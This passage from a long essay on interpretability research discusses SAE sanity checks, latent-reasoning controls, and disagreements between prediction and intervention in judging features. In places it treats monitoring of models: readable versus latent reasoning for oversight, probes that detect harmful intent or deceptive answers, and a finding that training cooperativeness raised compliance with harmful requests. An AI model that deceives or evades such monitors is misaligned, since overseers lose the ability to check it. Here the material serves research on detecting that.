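In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE starts with random directions and adjusts them during training. One version let each direction turn at most about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Another fixed the directions completely, and a third fixed the random weights that largely determine which inputs activate each feature. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the network's own features, these restrictions should lower those scores considerably.

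The main results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes on SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The targeted edits test whether an edit can change a single fact, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The restricted SAE did as well as the trained one even on this test, so the problem extends beyond readability.

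The 37-degree limit still lets the SAE learn a lot. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine similarity close to zero. A direction can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58, and success at targeted edits fell to about 0.6. The results show convincingly that good scores don't require accurate directions, but they don't show that random directions are as good as trained ones.

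The third version gives more reason to doubt descriptions. Although the inputs that activated each feature depended largely on random weights, about 30% of the features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a researcher could easily find enough convincing examples in such an SAE to fill a paper.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common directions and missed the rare ones. If language models are similar, a list of readable features could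 look comprehensive and still omit whatever the model does only in unusual situations.

### Latent thoughts that look like reasoning

Korznikov and colleagues see their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The same mistake occurs in work that doesn't use SAEs. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its own activations back in as the next input several times before it writes anything. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts.

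Earlier studies had found patterns in latent thoughts that looked like familiar ways of reasoning. Models trained with a method called Coconut to find paths through a network of linked concepts seemed to search several paths at once and gradually narrow them down to the right one. Other models were trained with a method called CODI to solve arithmetic problems, and translating their latent thoughts into words revealed intermediate results.

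Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for these patterns in models that lacked the supposed cause. One control had the same training stages as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of thoughts and fed nothing back, yet it showed the same apparent search for a path. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured how often each model still answered correctly.

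| Model | Paths, with thoughts | Paths, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's thoughts looked most like a search when it was finding paths, but removing them barely affected its performance on that task. Removing them severely hurt its performance on arithmetic, even though the intermediate results that people could read in them did not match the order of the steps well. Someone who judged by readability would have wrongly concluded that the thoughts mattered for finding paths rather than for arithmetic.

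Because a model can compensate for a missing part, the researchers also ran each model on a different problem and patched in the thoughts from the original one. In the path task, this restored almost none of the original answer. In arithmetic, patching in all the thoughts together restored more of it than patching in any other part, for both Coconut and CODI. The main experiments used models built on GPT-2 small, and larger models may depend on their thoughts differently.

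### Chess concepts that had no name

These experiments show that readability is not a sufficient reason to accept a feature, but not whether it is necessary. The best evidence on that comes from networks that outperform people. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

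They compared positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along a worse alternative. If z⁺ is the list of activations for a preferred position and z⁻ the list for its counterpart, they searched for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for as many pairs as possible, using few non-zero weights. They kept directions that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero and that seemed to be new, in the sense that AlphaZero's own games accounted for them better than human games did.

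Four grandmasters then attempted chess puzzles that illustrated some of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study was small, with only a few dozen puzzles per player, and the grandmasters may partly have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like. A comparison group that studied its solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to separate this from learning the concepts. Even so, the researchers found the concepts without being able to name them, and had good evidence that AlphaZero used something like them. Accepting only features that people can already read would have excluded these concepts at the outset, but a weaker rule, that people must be able to learn what a feature means, would have allowed them.

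### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features might fail even the weaker rule. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) considers adversarial examples, many of which are pictures with changes too slight for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. In one case, a network recognised a panda in the original picture but classified the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

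Researchers initially assumed that such networks had picked up random quirks of their training images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat", although people still saw a dog. They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. It recognised the real objects far more often than chance. The new network must therefore have learned to recognise cats from patterns that people could not see in the altered pictures and that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

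Buckner argues that it is too early to conclude that these patterns are real properties of cats. They could be artefacts, which carry useful information but are produced by the method of observation. For instance, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. But a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking markings for them.

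Buckner suggests two ways to test whether a pattern is more than an artefact, neither of which requires anyone to understand the pattern first. One, which Culcu also proposed, is to check whether networks of different designs learn the same pattern. The other is to intervene, because a reliable indicator may give no control over what it indicates. Buckner reliably got a migraine aura when cycling through a certain forest in Germany on sunny days, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees, just as pushing a barometer's needle does not change the weather. If scientists could use a pattern that a network had found in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact.

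Buckner also discusses an argument for why readability might matter. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of which things are alike because it helped their ancestors survive. If so, a feature that matches a human concept is more likely to track something useful than a random feature is. This is plausible for faces and animals, but much less so for protein folding, which our ancestors never needed to predict.

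### Unfamiliar concepts in scientific networks

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) describes what could happen if such patterns became important in science. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people. Researchers often worry that a network is doing something similar. Boge is concerned instead with a network that succeeds because it has found a pattern that holds generally but for which scientists have no concept.

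Boge does not think that present networks have concepts in the full sense. Instead, they have what Boge calls functional concept proxies, internal structures that serve as a concept in a particular task but lack its connections to other concepts. For example, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to identify those collisions. In one version of the experiment, the network then did no better than guessing. It had evidently been relying on the mass, although its inputs were more basic measurements.

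Another network, SciNet, learned to predict a pendulum's motion using three internal units. One unit tracked how quickly friction slows the pendulum, another tracked how strongly a force pulls it back to the centre, and the third was barely active.

In both cases, physics already had the concept, so researchers knew which quantities to compare with SciNet's units and could identify the proxy. If a network had learned something like quantum spin before physicists had thought of it, the same comparison might have shown a unit unrelated to any known quantity. Boge's argument therefore describes only what could happen, but it gives us a good reason not to dismiss a unit just because its activations make no sense to us.

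Some units make no sense because they represent nothing useful. Boge mentions a network that generated pictures of bedrooms, some with greyish-violet smudges. When researchers removed the units responsible for such flaws, the pictures improved. Someone who only inspected the smudge units would find them as mysterious as a unit that represents an undiscovered quantity, but removing the latter would make its network perform worse.

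### Whether networks compute in readable units

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, who led the experiment on detecting harmful intent, has objected to the common practice of ranking SAE features by how easily people or language models can describe them. The practice assumes that a person could understand the network's own variables one at a time. The theory of superposition doesn't imply this. A network could store all its variables as overlapping directions, as the theory proposes, and many of them could still mean nothing to a person.

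A computer program that repeats a calculation five times needs a variable to count the repetitions. This variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked for a common theme among the inputs for which it was high would probably find none and give it a low interpretability score. The variable makes sense only to someone who knows what the rest of the program does.

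Ranking descriptions by readability can also favour the wrong one. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three variables for colour and three for shape. A large SAE might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "green square". All nine would be readable, and people might find "red circle" easier to recognise in examples than "red". But the list would hide the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately.

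Smith also draws on Dennett's argument that a system can know something without having any part that represents it. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small calculations together produce that behavior, with no variable for the rule. In that case, there would be no "knight rule" feature to find, whether understandable to people or not.

Researchers have found many readable features, but this is unconvincing as a defense of readable features if they discarded the unreadable candidates along the way. Audits that include every neuron, as Cammarata's do, are better evidence, and a small unexplained remainder counts against Smith's picture. But an audit could still miss a purely internal job, like the counter's.

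### Oversight and new words

A stronger argument for requiring readability is that people need it to make decisions, whether or not networks need it to function. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a model can do little with the information that the value along some unnamed direction is high. A detector can still use an unreadable feature to raise an alarm, as the probe for harmful intent does. But someone must then work out whether the alarm is justified, which is much easier if they know what the detector responds to.

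Whether people can understand a model's features matters in practice when the model uses latent reasoning, which happens in activations instead of text. People can read written reasoning and look for signs of harmful intentions, although Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They can't do this with latent reasoning. That is a good reason for developers to prefer models that people can monitor, but it doesn't imply that the unreadable features of other models are unreal.

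If people lack the right concepts, they could also try to acquire them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words for concepts that people and models don't yet share. To teach a model such a word, they add a token to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that token, until using the word in a prompt has the intended effect. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

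Both of those words express ideas that people already had. It is harder to coin a word for something only the model represents and teach people what it means. The chess study suggests that experts can learn such things from well-chosen examples. People could still misunderstand a word that reliably changes a model's behaviour, so they would need to test their understanding by predicting the word's effect in new cases.

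### How researchers could settle the question

Because readable features can be misleading, asking how strongly readability supports a claim is more useful than asking whether it is sufficient. Suppose that 90% of the features a network uses are readable, but so are 85% of the candidates it doesn't use. Learning that a candidate is readable then multiplies the odds that the network uses it by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% chance to 51%. If the figures for abstract features were 60% and 5%, readability would multiply the odds by 12 and raise the chance from 50% to 92%.

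Researchers could estimate such figures by sampling candidates regardless of how readable they are and testing each one with interventions. Other people, who don't know the results, would judge whether the candidates are readable. Researchers should report single-word and abstract features separately, given what Heap and colleagues found. The descriptions should also meet the stricter standard that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend: they should distinguish a feature from similar ones and hold up against counterexamples.

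One clear case could show that readability isn't necessary. Researchers would need to find a direction that predicts and controls a network's behaviour on new inputs, has counterparts in separately trained networks, and still can't be explained by people after a serious attempt. They should decide in advance how much time and teaching to allow, because people might always understand it eventually. AlphaZero's concepts don't qualify, because the grandmasters seem to have learned them. The invisible patterns in photographs come closer, but Ilyas and colleagues identified them by their effect on training, not as directions inside a network.

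## Which test should count for more when prediction and intervention disagree

If readability is only weak evidence, researchers have to rely mainly on prediction and intervention, and these can disagree. A feature may predict what a network will do even though changing the feature has no effect, or the opposite of the expected effect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in small networks that classify strings of parentheses, reported in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

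### Two rules that agree on the training data

The networks had to label each string as valid or invalid, and two rules fitted every example in their training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. "(())" is valid under both rules and "(()" under neither. The string "())(()" separates them:

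| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing parentheses, so it is valid under the equal-count rule. But its third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening one to match, so it is invalid under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues use the term "violation" for any position where the running total of opening minus closing parentheses is below zero.

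The researchers trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the order of the data. All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting. Sixty-six networks classified all of these strings as valid, as the equal-count rule implies, and 28 classified at least 90% as invalid, as the nesting rule implies. Eighteen networks with a single layer only checked whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

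### Predicting the rule from attention heads

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its verdict. In the string above, for example, a head might single out the violation by giving the third symbol a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1. They counted a head as tracking violations if some cut-off weight separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

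Most of these heads fell into two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violations. Among the networks with a tracking head, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% had the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

Tracking heads were good predictors of how a network would classify the new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head classified most of the new strings as invalid. But about a third of the networks that did this had no tracking head, so the method missed them.

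Li and colleagues also tested their forecasts on networks they had not used to develop them. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

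On familiar settings, knowing only a network's depth and how it was trained gave better forecasts of its behaviour than looking inside it. When the combination of depth and weight penalty was new, looking inside became worthwhile. Forecasts based on the network's heads also got worse, but they remained much better than guessing.

### What happened when the researchers removed the pattern

To find out whether the networks used these heads, Li and colleagues made every head weight all earlier tokens equally. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Sign-matching heads, the more common type, therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule even though they interfered with it. The researchers got the same result when they changed one head at a time, and when they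 replaced each head's weights with their average.

Prediction and intervention disagree less than they first appear to. For this comparison, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations instead. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for their forecasts, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. Heads classified on the new strings also predict the rule well, so the two tests do disagree about those heads, but not about every head behind the original forecasts.

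Another result is more worrying for anyone who relies on ablation. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

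They also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these were the same word in every training example. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

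In 59 of these models, a head in an early layer concentrated on the main clause's verb. The published figures imply that about 76% of the 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The feature predicted whether a model favoured the rule but seemed neither to support nor to interfere with it.

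Li and colleagues reach the instrumentalist conclusion that a pattern can belong in a theory of a network if it gives correct predictions, whether or not it is part of the mechanism. They compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers. They acknowledge that their tasks were artificial, that they knew the possible rules in advance, and that they needed many networks to find the association. They describe the reversal in the parentheses task as "a proof of existence", not a general result.

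### Evidence that causal features predict better

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that prediction and intervention usually favour the same features. They tried to predict whether one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, would answer a given prompt correctly. They used five tasks and made two kinds of change to each, such as adding typos or translating the prompt.

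Their best method, counterfactual simulation, builds on the interchange interventions described earlier. Suppose the task is to say whether a price lies between two limits, and researchers have found a direction that represents whether the price is above the lower limit. They record its value on a new prompt and patch that value into runs on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, so the researchers forecast a correct answer.

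This method had the highest AUC in eight of the ten tests on changed prompts. The table shows four of these tests, with the better of two standard confidence scores for comparison.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who gave something to whom, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
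| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In the price task, the probe had an AUC of 0.96 when prices were in dollars, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. Its AUC fell to 0.63 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, presumably because the probe had learned something that depended on the currency.

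Counterfactual simulation has an unfair advantage because researchers must supply the right algorithm. A fairer comparison is to train the same kind of probe on different parts of the model. Averaged over the ten tests, the AUC was about 0.78 for probes on the causal variables, 0.71 for probes on the last token and 0.68 for probes on parts that play no causal role in the task. Probing the causal variables therefore helps, but by less than the headline results suggest.

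Huang and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch in early layers, where some representations had strong causal effects but were poor at predicting whether the model would be right. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. A car can't win a race without fuel, but if all the cars start with fuel, it doesn't help anyone pick the winner.

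These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two studies compared different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned, while Huang and colleagues compared many prompts for a single network. We can use a side effect of learning a rule to identify which networks learned it, even if it doesn't help explain why one of them fails on a particular prompt.

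### Features that predict but do not steer

Larger models provide more cases where a feature passes one test and fails the other, though the two tests can also agree. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) described SAE features in a small Gemma model that were active almost exclusively on people and things the model knew about, or almost exclusively on unknown ones. Increasing the activation of a "known" feature when someone asked about an invented athlete made the model more likely to make up an answer, so prediction and intervention agreed.

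In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish known from unknown entities. The best single feature did so with an AUC of 0.814. A probe scored 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error. Steering the feature had no effect on whether the model declined to answer at the right times.

Removing 200 features at once had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones. But when Vicentino checked the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The intervention made the model invent more and did not improve its calibration. Calibration is hard to test on a model that starts with only 8% correct answers, but the experiment does show that a large, statistically significant effect can support the wrong label.

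In another experiment from 2026, an independent researcher trained a small Gemma model to write with a personality specified in the prompt as numbers, such as 0.9 for neuroticism. The activations of several SAE features had correlations of up to about 0.9 with the neuroticism number, but steering those features did little to the model's writing. Steering along a direction calculated from the contrast between anxious and calm text did change the writing, and none of those features were among that direction's 32 largest components.

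The two results conflict less than they seem to. The features predicted the number in the prompt well, but in a later test that number had almost no correlation with how neurotic the model's responses were. The features would therefore have been useless for predicting the behaviour, and steering confirmed that they were not personality features. Researchers who report that a feature is predictive should say whether it predicts the input or the output.

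In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, of which 144 were dangerous. The model missed 79 of the dangerous cases, although a probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Steering the SAE features most associated with danger corrected none of the 79 errors.

However, doctors had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83, so some of the probe's success may reflect writing style. The SAE was also poor, with about 1,455 features active on each token when there should be few, so the failure to steer is weak evidence about features in general.

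The two tests often agree. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports that a direction detects deceptive answers in four models with up to 70 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.97, and that adding it to the activations makes the models more honest. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes directions that researchers can use both to identify a model's output language and to change it.

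### Why the tests can disagree

Prediction and intervention can disagree because the feature and the behaviour have a common cause. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gains and losses, some settled and some still open, and asked how much it would bet next. One direction in the model's activations distinguished settled from open outcomes, even in new stories. At first it also seemed to predict the bets, which rose by about 84 Swiss francs for each standard deviation along the direction. But other differences between the prompts, such as the topic and the sums involved, had influenced both the activations along that direction and the bets. After the researchers accounted for these differences, the increase fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Steering along the direction left the typical bet unchanged.

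Training can also be the common cause. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. If so, whatever leads a network to learn the rule also tends to produce the heads, and removing the heads after training would not remove the rule.

Another reason is that backup components may compensate when researchers remove a feature. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that backups are also hard to detect by removing one component at a time. Eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small ranked low in importance when researchers tested them this way, but near the top once researchers had removed the main heads.

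Prediction and intervention can disagree when a component opposes the behaviour it accompanies. Fire engines outside a building are strong evidence of a fire, but sending them away would make the fire worse. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that plays a similar role. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head responds by lowering the probability of "love", which raises the probability of "war". The head's activity is therefore a sign that earlier parts of the model are predicting a repeated word, but removing the head makes repetition more likely.

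Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such components, which they call counterweights, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal that determined whether the model called a statement true or false. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much a later component, r, contributed to the correct answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

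E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ_r is its response to the signal. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. The component then contributes −2 in the normal model, so it opposes the correct answer. If researchers remove the signal, the component contributes 1. Its response to the signal hasn't changed, but researchers may think it has switched on to repair the damage.

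Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to it, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that affect words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Because a counterweight's activity follows the signal it opposes, researchers could use it to predict the answer even though it pushes against that answer. The sign-matching heads could be counterweights too, but Li and colleagues think it more likely that they are side effects or malfunction on new strings.

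### Forecasting, editing and explaining

Someone who wants to forecast a network's behaviour should give more weight to successful predictions on new kinds of input than to interventions. A sign-matching head is useful for forecasting even though it interferes with the rule it predicts. But a forecast based on a side effect works only while the side effect and the behaviour occur together. If developers trained networks to have sign-matching heads, the heads might no longer be evidence about the rule. When two features predict familiar behaviour equally well, the results of Huang and colleagues are a good reason to trust the one with a causal role.

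For editing a network, intervention should count for more, and researchers should test it on the kind of input where they will use the edit. They should also count the correct outputs that the edit spoils. In the medical experiment, a small push along a direction that separated the model's correct detections from its misses corrected 5 of the 79 missed dangers and spoiled 5 of the 65 that the model had caught. A push ten times as large corrected 19 and spoiled 4, which is an improvement but leaves 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

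An edit can also have a real effect that is too weak or inconsistent to be useful. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They discarded features that mainly tracked question format or answer order. Changing the remaining features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random ones, but rarely changed the answer. The direction of the shift also varied when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

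Explaining a behaviour requires both prediction and intervention, but they don't always deserve equal weight. Only an intervention with the expected effect can show that a network uses a feature. An intervention with no effect is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because other parts of the network may take over the feature's role or the researchers may have tested the wrong inputs. If the effect is the opposite of what they expected, researchers should check whether one part of the network is counteracting another before they discard the feature.

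Using the tests together can also narrow the search for features that affect a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared the SAE features that a truth probe relied on with those that Gemma 2 9B's answers were most sensitive to. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones.

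### An experiment on large models

Nobody yet knows how often the tests conflict in large models, or whether causal features would still predict better there if researchers had no algorithm to supply. To find out, researchers would need to experiment on many related models whose behaviour differs in ways that are hard to foresee.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) produced something close to this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three language models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. For example, training the models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. The study did not use features to predict these changes, but it provides baselines for doing so. The changes caused by training on examples of a trait correlated at 0.71 with the changes in other models given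 the same training, at 0.58 with the changes when a prompt simply told the model to adopt the trait, and at about 0.35 with forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5.

The experiment could have four steps:

1. Using only familiar prompts, researchers measure how well each feature predicts a model's behaviour and how much changing the feature affects it. They also check for backups before they conclude that a feature has no effect.
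2. They form pairs of features that predict familiar behaviour equally well, where only one of the two affects it.
3. They use each group of features to forecast how the models will behave on unfamiliar prompts, and record the forecasts before running any of those prompts. Some of the traits, and one whole family of models, should play no part in developing the forecasts.
4. They compare the two groups with each other and with the baselines.

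Matching the features in the second step is essential. Without it, the causal features might do better just because they were better predictors to begin with. If they forecast unfamiliar behaviour better than the features they are matched with, intervention provides information that prediction on familiar prompts does not. If the two groups do equally well, the instrumentalist is right that a forecaster can ignore causal roles. If neither group exceeds the correlation of 0.58, it would be easier to give the model a prompt and see what it does. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the causal features would forecast better, but by a modest margin.

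## Whether a successful intervention identifies a single feature

If researchers change the value along a direction and the output changes exactly as they predicted, they have shown that the direction can affect the output. But the network may not normally use that direction, and changing another one might have worked just as well. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because another component may be doing the same job. Two calculations small enough to do by hand show how each problem arises.

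### Two neurons that do the same job

In an earlier example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to neurons A and B and outputs the larger of the two. Because A and B are always equal in normal use, a network that outputs the smaller of the two would behave identically until somebody intervened.

| Input | Intervention | Output if the network takes the larger | Output if it takes the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
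| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the network takes the larger of the two neurons' values, removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, while someone who raised one at a time, as in the last row, would conclude that each is enough by itself. Both experiments are sound, but removing a neuron tests whether the network needs it, and raising it tests whether it is sufficient.

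Researchers could find such backups by removing components in pairs, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Removing the main components first and then testing the rest one at a time takes far fewer tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found the backup heads in GPT-2 small this way, but the method only works if researchers already know the main components.

### A patch that opens an unused route

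The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network uses a feature when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching can lead to this mistake. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second determines the output but is 0 on every real input, so the output is also 0 on every real input. The network therefore doesn't use the concept.

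A researcher now patches from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The value along this direction is 0.71 for the first input and −0.71 for the second. The patch raises the second input's value by 1.41, which adds 1 to both of its activations. They become (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

| Patch | Activations afterwards | Output |
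|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the other diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal correlates with the concept because of one neuron and influences the output because of the other. A probe could read the concept perfectly from the diagonal's value, and patching the diagonal changes the output, so it would pass both kinds of test. But no real input produces the activations (0, 1).

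The table could also describe a layer with two features, one per diagonal, whose effects of 1 and −1 cancel whenever both change together, as they do on every real input. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't strictly rule out such cancelling features in real models. They find them implausible because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and because such directions exist even where training can't have put them there.

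### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using a well-studied task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal which name came first, and that later heads use this signal to copy the right name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

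The researchers used training to find the direction that best switched the signal when patched. They did this once among the neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after that layer. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
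|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, without the part that the relevant later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned direction among the neurons behaves like the diagonal. Patching it has a considerable effect, but most of that effect disappears when the unread part is removed, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. The researchers therefore accept the residual stream direction as faithful to what the model does. They also checked that the heads known to send the signal write to it.

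They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is their best evidence that an intervention can succeed even if the layer has learned nothing about names.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. Changing one layer's weights can make a larger version of GPT-2 output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many layers, such an edit is nearly equivalent to a single-direction intervention that depends on the unread part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

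### The reply from the inventors of the method

Several of the researchers who developed the method for finding these directions disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the directions reflect how networks actually represent things, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

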